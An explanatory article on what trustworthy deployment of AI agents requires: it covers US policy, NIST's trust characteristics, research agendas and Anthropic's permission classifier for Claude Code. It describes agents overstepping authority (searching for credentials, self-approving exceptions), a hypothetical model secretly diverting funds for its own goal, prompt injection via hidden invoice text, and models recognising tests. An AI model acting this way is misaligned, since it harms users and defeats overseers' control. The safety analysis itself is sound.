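# Trustworthy deployment of AI agents: what it requires in research and engineering

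## What "safe, secure and trustworthy" asks of an AI agent

Trustworthy deployment of AI agents means putting them to real use only where evidence that others can examine shows that people can rely on them for that use. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools in a loop to complete a task. Agents now write and run code, manage files and carry out tasks across several applications. Deployment includes use by a developer's own staff as well as by customers.

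An error can do more harm when an AI agent makes it than when a chatbot does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a research survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, points out that readers can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. An agent with access to a bank account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

### An agent and its four parts

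*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an agent that files travel expenses. An employee gives the agent photos of receipts from a trip. The agent transcribes each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks the employee for permission to open the expense policy on the shared drive, reads the policy once permission is given, and continues with the claim. In this section, the agent can also reimburse the employee and pay open hotel invoices, which goes slightly beyond Anthropic's example.

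Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the general ability to read a receipt and plan the next step. The harness is the software and instructions that run the loop and set its rules. For example, it might require the agent to flag any amount over a hundred dollars, or to get the employee's confirmation before submitting anything. Tools are the services the agent can operate, such as email, a calendar or the expense software it needs to file the receipt. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. A laptop inside the company network exposes far more than a personal phone does.

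The harm an agent can do depends on its tools and their limits as well as its model, though most public argument about AI concerns the model. A well-trained model can still do damage through a payment tool with no spending limit, and a mediocre one may do little harm if it can only draft claims for a person to send. Another survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), concludes that researchers have to judge the trustworthiness of the whole system. Syed and colleagues' definition of an agent also includes that people oversee it much less often than it acts; the expense agent, for example, may take forty actions and ask one question.

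### Where the phrase comes from

The words "safe, secure and trustworthy" took hold in American policy in July 2023. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, as Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) reported. A notice by EPIC, an American privacy group, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

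The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups companies' commitments under safety, security, and trust. For safety, the companies promised to test systems before release, with outsiders taking part, and to publish the results. For security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against thieves and insiders, and to reward people who report flaws. Trust covered labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what a model can and cannot do, privacy, and research on bias. The commitments hardly address agents. The closest they come is one item in the list of risks for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), which covers the effects of tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems.

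President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight guiding principles is that AI must be safe and secure. To meet this principle, the order calls for repeatable, standardised evaluations before systems go into use and monitoring of their performance afterwards. Monitoring suits agents well because much of what they do depends on an environment that no laboratory test fully reproduces.

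The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a presidential letter in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also required officials to review all agency actions taken under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy. Revoking Order 14110 therefore did not automatically end those actions.

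The phrase is still used outside Washington. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of four themes of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations (2026) convened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Meanwhile, a 2026 executive order directs American agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

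### What NIST counts as trustworthy

The fullest official account of "trustworthy" predates the executive order and outlasted it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement and standards agency, published it in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The middle column below condenses NIST's account, and the right-hand column applies it to the expense agent.

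| Characteristic | Meaning | In the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions | It reads the right amount from a crumpled receipt as well as from a clean PDF |
| Safe | Under defined conditions the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | It does not pay the same hotel bill five times |
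| Secure and resilient | Protections prevent unauthorised access and use, and the system withstands or recovers from unexpected events | A forged invoice cannot redirect a payment, and a network failure does not corrupt a claim |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs | The employee can see every payment and knows who answers for it |
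| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means for its purpose | An accountant can find out why a dinner went under "client entertainment" |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system's design limits intrusion and leaves people control over facts about themselves | It does not copy a pharmacy receipt to a shared folder |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers look for harmful bias and discrimination and reduce them | It does not query foreign-language receipts more often without good reason |

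NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. The characteristics can conflict. A complete log of the agent's actions helps the accountant but also exposes the pharmacy receipt. NIST gives no formula for resolving such conflicts and sets no passing score. It leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement in the setting where the system will be used.

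The list may change, because NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to the notice at the head of the framework, the White House instructed NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

### Safe, secure and trustworthy as separate demands

NIST treats safety and security as parts of trustworthiness, so the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" is a little redundant. In engineering, it still helps to define the three terms separately. An agent is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm in its conditions of use, secure if it withstands deliberate attempts to subvert it, and trustworthy if evidence justifies relying on it for a stated purpose.

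A technically secure AI system can still do harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes in summarising a point raised by participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents. For example, an expense agent that no outsider can hijack may still record every dinner twice. An agent can also be reliable in ordinary use but insecure. It may process honest receipts correctly for a year and then pay a fraudster on the first forged invoice.

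Safety and security therefore need different tests. Testers check safety by varying ordinary working conditions, such as faded ink, two currencies or a colleague with the same surname. To check security, they need an opponent who studies the defence before choosing an attack. A good average over a thousand random receipts is therefore weak evidence about how the agent will handle a receipt written to deceive it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, also distinguishes accidental damage by agents from deliberate attacks on them, and worries more about the attacks.

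Whether an agent is trustworthy depends on what other people can know about it. If a developer discloses nothing about its tests of an expense agent, a company that buys the agent has no grounds for trusting it, even if it is safe and secure. Validation can provide those grounds, and NIST borrows a definition of it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use". Evidence that the agent handles domestic receipts under a hundred dollars therefore does not show that it can handle foreign invoices for ten thousand.

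### Four causes of harmful action

When an agent does something harmful, the right fix depends on the cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of a permission check for the company's coding agent, distinguishes four causes.

Overeagerness is the hardest to spot because the action looks like sensible problem-solving. The agent understands the user's goal but takes a step towards it that the user never authorised. In the expense case, the system rejects the hotel charge for exceeding the cap, so the agent finds a manager's password in a shared file and approves the exception itself. In a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a coding agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking.

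In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent stays within what it believes is its task but has a fact wrong, often how far the consequences of its actions reach. For example, an agent told to reimburse "Martin" might pick the closest match in the payroll directory and pay the wrong Martin. Or it might submit forty trial claims to the live expense system, believing it to be a test copy.

In a prompt injection attack, an adversary plants instructions in content that the agent will read, to turn it away from the user's task. A hotel invoice might contain a line in white type on a white background, instructing any software that processes the file to send the balance to a new account. Syed and colleagues trace the weakness to a basic property of current language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. An expense agent cannot avoid untrusted text because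 it has to read other people's invoices.

The last cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own, which no user or attacker gave it. Here the expense agent would divert small sums to rent computing power for that goal and label them as taxi fares. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release.

All four can look identical in the payment log, as a payment to an account the employee never approved. Anthropic concludes that a check on actions should block the payment whatever the cause. That is sound, but the company still needs to know the cause to fix the underlying problem. Better invoice screening helps against a forger but not against paying the wrong Martin, which calls for a clearer payroll directory.

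Official definitions also separate safety from security. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. The practices define a "control incident" through significant "uninstructed" actions, those that neither the operator nor any adversary directed, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions. An unauthorised payment by an overeager agent could therefore count as a control incident, but the same payment after a prompt injection would not, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction.

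### From an aim to a decision

Nobody can directly build or test an aim such as "the expense agent should be safe." Putting it into practice takes a chain of five stages: aim, requirement, mechanism, measurement and decision. The same chain fits a company's product and a government's guidance, and it makes it easier to see where an effort stopped short. Syed and colleagues propose a longer version for agents, a lifecycle of six phases from specification to monitoring. Each phase has expected evidence and a gate that the project must pass. They say nobody has yet validated the lifecycle empirically.

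The company's money should go only where its people intend, so one requirement is that the agent must not pay anyone the user did not approve. The requirement needs to define approval, because it is unclear whether "sort out my hotel bills" approves a payment to the hotel, or whether last month's approval of the same hotel covers this month's new account number. Anthropic saw this problem in the dangerous actions that its permission check had let through. In most cases, the check had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier covered the action. A usable requirement would therefore state that the user must confirm the payee, the account and a maximum amount, and that text inside a receipt never counts as confirmation.

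The mechanism could sit in any of the four parts. For example, developers could train the model to ask before paying, write a rule into the harness, or give the agent a payment tool that accepts only accounts on a list, which the employee maintains on a separate screen that the agent cannot access. The restricted tool applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. This tool works against all four causes, provided the agent has no other way to pay or to change the list. However, the agent could still pay an approved hotel twice, and a forger could still persuade the employee to add a false account.

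To measure this, testers would assemble several hundred claims, some with payees who lack approval. The set would include near-identical names and invoices with planted instructions. Testers would count how often the agent pays an unapproved payee. They would also count how often it refuses a payment the employee approved, because an agent that refused every payment would meet the requirement.

Based on the result, the company might release the agent to all staff, cap it at a hundred dollars per payment, require a person to confirm every transfer, or withdraw it. If the company would have released the agent whatever the result, the measurement had no effect on deployment. Someone needs to be responsible for the threshold, which should preferably be set before the test. Developers sometimes write the whole chain down as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system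 is safe enough for a stated use.

### Error rates, and why long tasks are demanding

Two rates describe any check that allows or blocks an agent's actions. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through:

false-negative rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks:

false-positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

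The denominators differ, so a company can't tell from either rate alone how often something will go wrong. For deliberate attacks, testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

The two error rates trade off against each other. The first stage of Anthropic's check, which is instructed to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The complete check missed 17% of the overeager actions but blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 recorded cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

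A check's false-negative rate applies only to the dangerous actions that an agent attempts. Suppose the expense agent attempts one in six of every thousand steps, and the check misses 17% of them. The chance of harm per action is then 0.006 × 0.17, or about 0.1%. For a single action most companies would accept that. Over a long task the chance of at least one harmful action grows with the number of actions *n*:

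P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the risk is about 1% over ten actions, 9.5% over a hundred, and 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) over a thousand. Keeping the risk of a thousand-action task to 1% would require a chance per action of about one in 100,000.

The formula assumes that every action carries the same chance of harm and that what happens at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. There are several reasons to doubt this for agents. Qi and colleagues observe that a small error early in a task can cascade into later, more serious ones. For example, an expense agent that misreads the currency of a trip will get every later receipt wrong. A planted instruction stays in the agent's working text and may influence many steps. Blocked attempts may also come in runs. Anthropic's check stops the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in total, as a backstop against an agent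 that keeps pursuing an outcome the user would not want. Such a rule makes most sense if one blocked attempt makes another more likely.

Dependence between actions can make the true chance of harm lower or higher than 63%. If a single misreading at the start decided the outcome of all thousand actions, the chance of any harm would be just 0.1%, but all thousand actions would then be harmful. If no task ever contained more than one harmful action, some harm would be certain in every task. The expected number of harmful actions is one per task in all these cases, because expectations add whether or not events are independent. A company that knows only the rate per action therefore cannot tell whether it faces frequent small losses or a rare large one. To find out, testers have to run whole tasks and record the trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations.

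Testing whole tasks takes a lot of work, and so does showing that a failure rate is very low. If testers see no failures in *n* independent and representative trials, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Reducing the number of actions that can do harm is often less work. If only twelve of the expense agent's thousand actions can move money, and the rest can only read files or draft text, the risk of a wrongful payment over the task falls from 63% to about 1.2%, assuming the same 0.1% risk per action.

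## How research agendas turn the aim into questions that can be tested

It is fairly easy to test whether an agent obeys a ban on payments to unapproved payees, but nobody yet knows how to measure or achieve much else that people want from agents. Scientists and funders collect these open problems in research agendas, hoping to steer researchers towards the most important ones. Funders can also back their choices with grants.

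### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, sets out the result. The lead writers, Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, started from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, and from other recent lists of priorities. Participants then commented on the draft over several rounds.

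The steering committee includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, all of whom took part in a personal capacity. Agreement among competitors from rival countries carries some weight, although a process like this also favours wording that nobody objects to.

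Casper and Mindermann arrange the research roughly in the order in which a developer would need it. Risk assessment estimates how severe and likely a harm is, so that the developer can decide whether to release the system. Next comes development, in which specification defines the behaviour people want, design produces a system to match, and verification checks whether the system matches. Control covers the running system, which people or software monitor so that they can step in, for instance by suspending the expense agent when its payments suddenly double.

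Validation checks whether the specification describes the right system, while verification checks whether the system meets the specification. Suppose an expense agent's specification forbids any hotel claim above the nightly cap. An agent that rejects every such claim passes verification, but it fails validation if the company lets staff exceed the cap during trade fairs. Testing the agent against the written rule would not reveal this mistake.

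The 2025 edition, which followed a first meeting in April of that year, had only these three areas. The new edition adds societal resilience because incidents increased despite efforts to prevent them. This area covers monitoring of AI use across society, incident response, and the institutions that agents will need, such as ways to trace an agent to the person responsible for it. The new edition also lists problems that became more urgent over the past year, including models that can tell when they are being tested and developers' growing use of AI systems to supervise other AI systems. A new companion report covers only agents.

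For agents, Casper and Mindermann list six priorities:

- safer design, including sandboxes that contain an agent's mistakes
- benchmarks (standard tests) that come closer to an agent's reliability in real use
- defences against prompt injection
- monitoring that lets people intervene while an agent is running
- red-teaming of several agents together
- infrastructure to identify agents, so that people can trace their actions

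Casper and Mindermann cite a finding that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same model does as a chatbot, so testing the underlying model is not enough. They also want evaluators to record the system's version, its environment, the task, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link the result to a real risk. These details matter because a good score for an expense agent without email access is weak evidence about the same agent with email access.

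Work on agents that deal with other agents is further behind. Developers do not currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competing or hostile agents. Researchers have found ways to make simpler AI systems cooperate, but nobody has yet applied these methods to the leading models.

The companion report sets out ten principles: least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. It also assigns the work of applying them. For least privilege, the agent's developer limits permissions to the current task, the company that deploys the agent decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud provider supplies an isolated place to run it. Without that division, each could assume that another had set the limit. The principles differ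 in maturity. Casper and Mindermann find the most agreement on design-stage controls and fewer established techniques for testing.

### A security roadmap from 2025

A year earlier, the American research funder Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks organised a workshop with a narrower aim, to list tasks for people who secure agents. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reports the results and was not formally peer reviewed. It divides the problem by what needs protection: the agent from outside attackers, the user's assets and goals from the agent itself, and everyone else from agents built to do harm.

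Protecting users from their own agents is difficult because the usual defence is to withhold access, which the agent needs to do its job. Nichols and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares health insurance policies. If it overlooks an important fact, it has done the job badly but has still pursued the user's goal. If somebody has set it up to steer every user towards one policy, it no longer serves that goal, even when the user would have picked that policy anyway. To distinguish the two cases, testers would have to examine how the agent searched as well as what it recommended.

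Agent attestation means verifying an agent's identity before dealing with it, to stop a malicious agent from exploiting another's reputation. Nichols and colleagues want to keep this check separate from any reputation score, because the identity has to keep working even as scoring schemes and marketplaces appear and disappear. In the expense case, attestation could confirm that a billing agent belongs to the hotel, but not that the hotel's bill is honest.

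A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, a company can use the list to see whether it is affected. An agent's list might cover its model, data sources, permissions and safeguards. But the same parts do not guarantee the same behaviour. Small changes to a model's weights can greatly change how it behaves, and an agent's memory changes with use, so two expense agents that were identical in January may treat the same invoice differently in June. Nichols and colleagues propose combining fixed records of code and settings with standard behavioural tests, which could at least show when two agents have started to behave differently.

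They also want agents to fail to a known, safe state, as a self-driving taxi slows and stops when something is wrong. Engineers would have to define what triggers the switch to that state and decide whether the agent finishes tasks it has begun. Logs should keep recording, but the agent's memory should accept little new material, in case an attacker is trying to poison it. Stopping at once is not always safe for the expense agent. If it halts after sending a transfer but before recording it, it could pay the hotel twice after a restart, so the recovery procedure would have to check the bank's records first.

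The roadmap labels each task by the kind of work it needs. Attestation, the bill of materials and safe failure are labeled as engineering needs, which seems to mean that builders can start on them without a scientific breakthrough. Detecting malicious intent from a model's internal workings is labeled as a research need. Many of the tasks lacked a standard test environment, so researchers could not compare their methods side by side.

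### What Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find out

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is a research agenda with three aims. The first is to explain why models that behave well in training go wrong when conditions change, and to forecast these failures. The second is to develop measurements and remedies that still work under new conditions. The third is to find ways to oversee AI systems whose work people cannot check directly, including groups of interacting agents.

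The questions about measurement bear most directly on deployment. Schmidt Sciences wants tests with construct validity, which measure the property they are supposed to measure, and predictive validity, which means their results predict behaviour in real use. The tests should also stay informative after developers start optimising for them. Applicants may study what evidence would justify relying on a test in a safety case, and what would show that the test is not reliable enough for a deployment decision. They may also study rare failures that may never appear in a finite set of trials.

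Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* deals with large populations of agents that work for different people or companies. An expense agent that settles a disputed bill with a hotel's billing agent is a small example. The funding call puts test environments first because progress on its other three topics is hard to evaluate without them. Those topics are how networks of agents behave and fail, how well the infrastructure between agents stands up to stress, and how people can oversee and control whole populations.

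Researchers have so far relied largely on stylised games and simulated social settings. Schmidt Sciences considers these useful but limited, and sets five requirements for new environments. The right-hand column below applies them to a simulated market of expense agents and hotel billing agents.

| Demand | Meaning | In the simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable | The environment holds a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge | Thousands of expense agents deal with hundreds of hotels |
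| High-fidelity | The agents behave like the most capable current ones, not like coarse abstractions | They run on current models instead of a few fixed rules |
| Externally valid | Researchers can state the conditions under which conclusions from the simulation hold, and those under which they do not | Testers can say whether a result for hotel bills also applies to medical bills |
| Safe and secure | Researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it | No real money moves, and no agent can reach a real bank |
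| Reproducible | Other researchers can compare methods | A second team can repeat the run with a different safeguard |

External validity is probably the hardest of the five to establish, though Schmidt Sciences does not rank them. Researchers can check the others largely in the lab, by counting agents, comparing stand-ins with leading models, trying to break out of the sandbox or repeating a run. External validity requires evidence from real deployments, which are often run by companies with little reason to share it.

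Making a simulation safer, more reproducible or larger can also make it less realistic. Removing real money makes the simulation safe, but it also removes the fraudsters whom real money attracts. Freezing the environment makes a run reproducible, but real attackers change their methods. To simulate thousands of agents, researchers may have to use smaller models in place of the best ones.

Running more simulated trials does not reveal failures on kinds of claims that the simulation omits. Suppose the expense agent handles 3,000 simulated claims without an error, which would normally be evidence of a failure rate below 0.1%. If one real claim in ten is of a kind missing from the simulation, and the agent fails on 5% of those, the real rate is at least 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, five times the supposed limit.

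Tests become even less reliable when models recognise them. Casper and Mindermann report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions. Schmidt Sciences invites methods that use data from real deployments to build test environments and check their validity. This is sensible, though such data would describe past agents and attackers better than future ones.

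### From "agents should know when to ask" to an experiment

The Singapore principle of human oversight includes approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. This requirement can't be tested as stated, and an agent that asked for approval before every step would meet it but be useless. The following experiment is an illustration, and its thresholds are only examples.

Testers first need definitions. The expense agent "asks" if it stops before making a payment and asks the employee about the specific point in doubt. A payment "needs a question" if two accountants, each working alone with the company's rules and the employee's instructions, both conclude that the payee, the account or the amount is unclear. Cases where the accountants disagree go into a separate group. If that group is large, the company's rules are unclear and need rewriting before anyone blames the agent.

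The hypothesis is that, on the kinds of claims the company handles every week, the agent misses fewer than 5% of the questions it needs to ask and asks unnecessarily about no more than 10% of the other payments.

The test set contains 300 pairs of claims. The two claims in a pair differ in one fact that decides whether the agent needs to ask a question. For example, both might concern the same hotel and amount, but one gives last month's account number and the other a new one. The deciding fact varies from pair to pair, so the agent can't succeed just by reacting to new account numbers.

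The agent's false-negative rate is the share of needed questions it fails to ask, and its false-positive rate is the share of payments needing no question on which it asks one.

The pairs reveal when an agent is relying on a crude rule. An agent that follows a rule such as "ask about anything over a hundred dollars" treats both claims in a pair alike if their amounts match. It either asks about both, so one question is needless, or asks about neither, so it misses one question. On such pairs, its rates of needless and missed questions add up to 100%, wherever the company sets the limit. An agent that asked at random would average the same total.

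The agent fails if it misses more than eight of the 300 needed questions. Eight is the most misses that still allows testers to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%, provided the cases are independent and representative. This standard is demanding, since an agent with a true miss rate of 2% would still fail about 15% of the time. The agent also fails if it asks needlessly on more than 30 of the other 300 claims. A simple count is enough there, because a needless question wastes minutes rather than money.

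Another 60 pairs cover kinds of claim the developers never saw, such as medical bills. With so few pairs, the results support a missed-question rate below 5% only if the agent misses none. If the agent passes the main test but misses one question here, the company could release it for the familiar claims and keep a person in charge of the rest.

The test can also fail. During a pilot, auditors could check a random sample of payments the agent made without asking, and estimate how often it failed to ask when it should have. If the rate were well above 5%, the test would lack predictive validity even though the agent had passed. Once developers had trained the agent on its mistakes, testers would need new test pairs.

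Even a perfect score would protect little money if employees approved every question without reading it. Casper and Mindermann warn of this danger when they call for designs that guard against overload and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. To measure it, testers need another experiment, in which they slip wrong payees into the questions and count how many the employees approve.

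### Are the agendas more than lists?

Most items in these agendas are still far from being experiments with a failure threshold, and a sceptic could reasonably call them wish lists. The six Singapore priorities for agents are unranked, and Casper and Mindermann concede that the contributors disagree about how to prioritise. The 2025 roadmap lists fifteen tasks on outside attacks, but Nichols and colleagues label them by type of work rather than urgency, so a research manager who could fund only two would get little help in choosing.

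There is also little proof that the advice works. For example, no one has yet tested Syed and colleagues' six-phase lifecycle empirically. A test could randomly assign similar agent projects to the lifecycle or to a company's usual process, then compare serious failures in the first year of use. Until someone does this, passing all the gates shows only that a project followed the method, which may or may not make agents safer. Casper and Mindermann likewise call their companion report's findings exploratory.

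They also concede that market incentives alone did not lead companies to mitigate some of the past year's prominent AI incidents, even though researchers had predicted them and had known for years how to mitigate them. More research questions would therefore not have prevented those incidents.

Defenders of agendas can answer that agendas are mainly useful for coordinating funding. No single laboratory has much reason to build a test environment that mostly benefits others, so a funder has to know that many researchers lack one. The workshop recorded that need in June 2025, and Schmidt Sciences, where one of the roadmap's three authors works, later put test environments first in its multi-agent call. This looks like an agenda influencing funding, although Schmidt Sciences credits three other papers as inspiring the call. The call's order of work also partly answers the complaint about priorities.

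Funding coordination is worthwhile only if the work eventually reaches deployed systems, and the record on this is mixed. Nichols and colleagues cite TrojAI, a programme that spent millions over six years on detecting models that somebody had secretly poisoned. The programme had some success, but its methods require knowing in advance examples of what a model classifies, and by mid-2025 nobody had extended them to the most capable models.

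Attestation has come further. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent now signs its web requests cryptographically, so that websites can verify where they came from. This is close to what the workshop participants wanted, but OpenAI applied an existing web standard, and Casper and Mindermann do not trace the feature to the workshop or to a research grant. They also report that leading laboratories independently began running agents in isolated environments. The companies built that safeguard before the agenda recommended it to others.

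## Anthropic: from five principles to an automatic check on each action

Anthropic published its principles for agents in August 2025. Over the next fourteen months it turned one of them, human control, into an automatic check on an agent's actions, measured how often the check fails, and announced the check as the default in most of its apps.

### Five principles and the rules made from them

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* lists five principles:

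- Humans keep control of how the agent pursues its goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions.
- People can see how the agent goes about a problem.
- The agent acts in line with human values and with what its users expect.
- The agent protects privacy over long or repeated tasks.
- The agent withstands attacks, including prompt injection and attacks through flawed tools.

Anthropic illustrates human control with an agent that manages expenses and finds that the company is overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations. The principle doesn't specify how small a subscription must be for the agent to cancel it without approval. Anthropic also concedes that reliable measures of whether an agent shares people's values are hard to build, and says that control and transparency are particularly important until it has them.

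Most of the product rules that followed are about control. In August 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could by default read files in the folder where the user started it, but had to ask before changing code or systems. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that users of the Claude apps could also set each action of a connected tool to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

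Approving dozens of actions one by one is tiring, so Anthropic added Plan Mode, in which Claude Code shows its intended steps in advance. The user can edit the plan, approve it as a whole and still step in later. Anthropic also places its models in ambiguous situations during training and rewards them for pausing to ask instead of assuming.

Some of these rules give more assurance than others. Software outside the model enforces a block on a tool, so the block holds whatever the model does. A pause depends on training, which only makes it more likely. Plan approval is in between, because an agent may have to depart from the approved plan when a step fails.

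### How users supervised the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sources of data. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's programming interface. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not join the calls into whole tasks. The second was Claude Code, where the researchers could follow sessions from start to finish, but only in one product that people use mostly for software.

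Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without stopping for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

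Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting are mostly mundane. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but the categories do not show which ones. Even experienced users did not interrupt more than 90% of turns. The figures show that people watch some of the time, but they are weak evidence that anyone would notice a dangerous command.

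The rise in auto-approval has other possible explanations. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken time to change their settings.

Anthropic lists further limits of the data, which cover one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude classified the risk of each call and the degree of human involvement, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the records by hand. They also could not tell real actions from tests. With those reservations, 73% of the calls through the programming interface appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task of a thousand calls would average about eight irreversible ones.

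### Why approval prompts stop working

People who have to approve every action eventually stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative, because users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented and only 3% of the individual requests. People seem to pay attention when they face one large decision instead of a hundred small ones, although plans may also need changes more often than commands do.

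Many users had already turned off at least some permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created standing permissions for shell commands, the text instructions that operate a computer. Most of these users had allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which permits almost anything because a Python program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

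A sandbox would protect these users better than no checks, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. Anthropic also notes that any task needing access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic wanted something that took less upkeep and still stopped the worst actions.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an early release for the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. An action goes through these steps:

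1. **Allowlist.** Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. **Edits inside the project.** Claude Code can change files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review the changes through version control, software that records the history of the code.
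3. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. The classifier first gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
4. **Reasoning stage.** If the fast filter flags the action, the classifier looks at the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.
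5. **Refusal.** When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.
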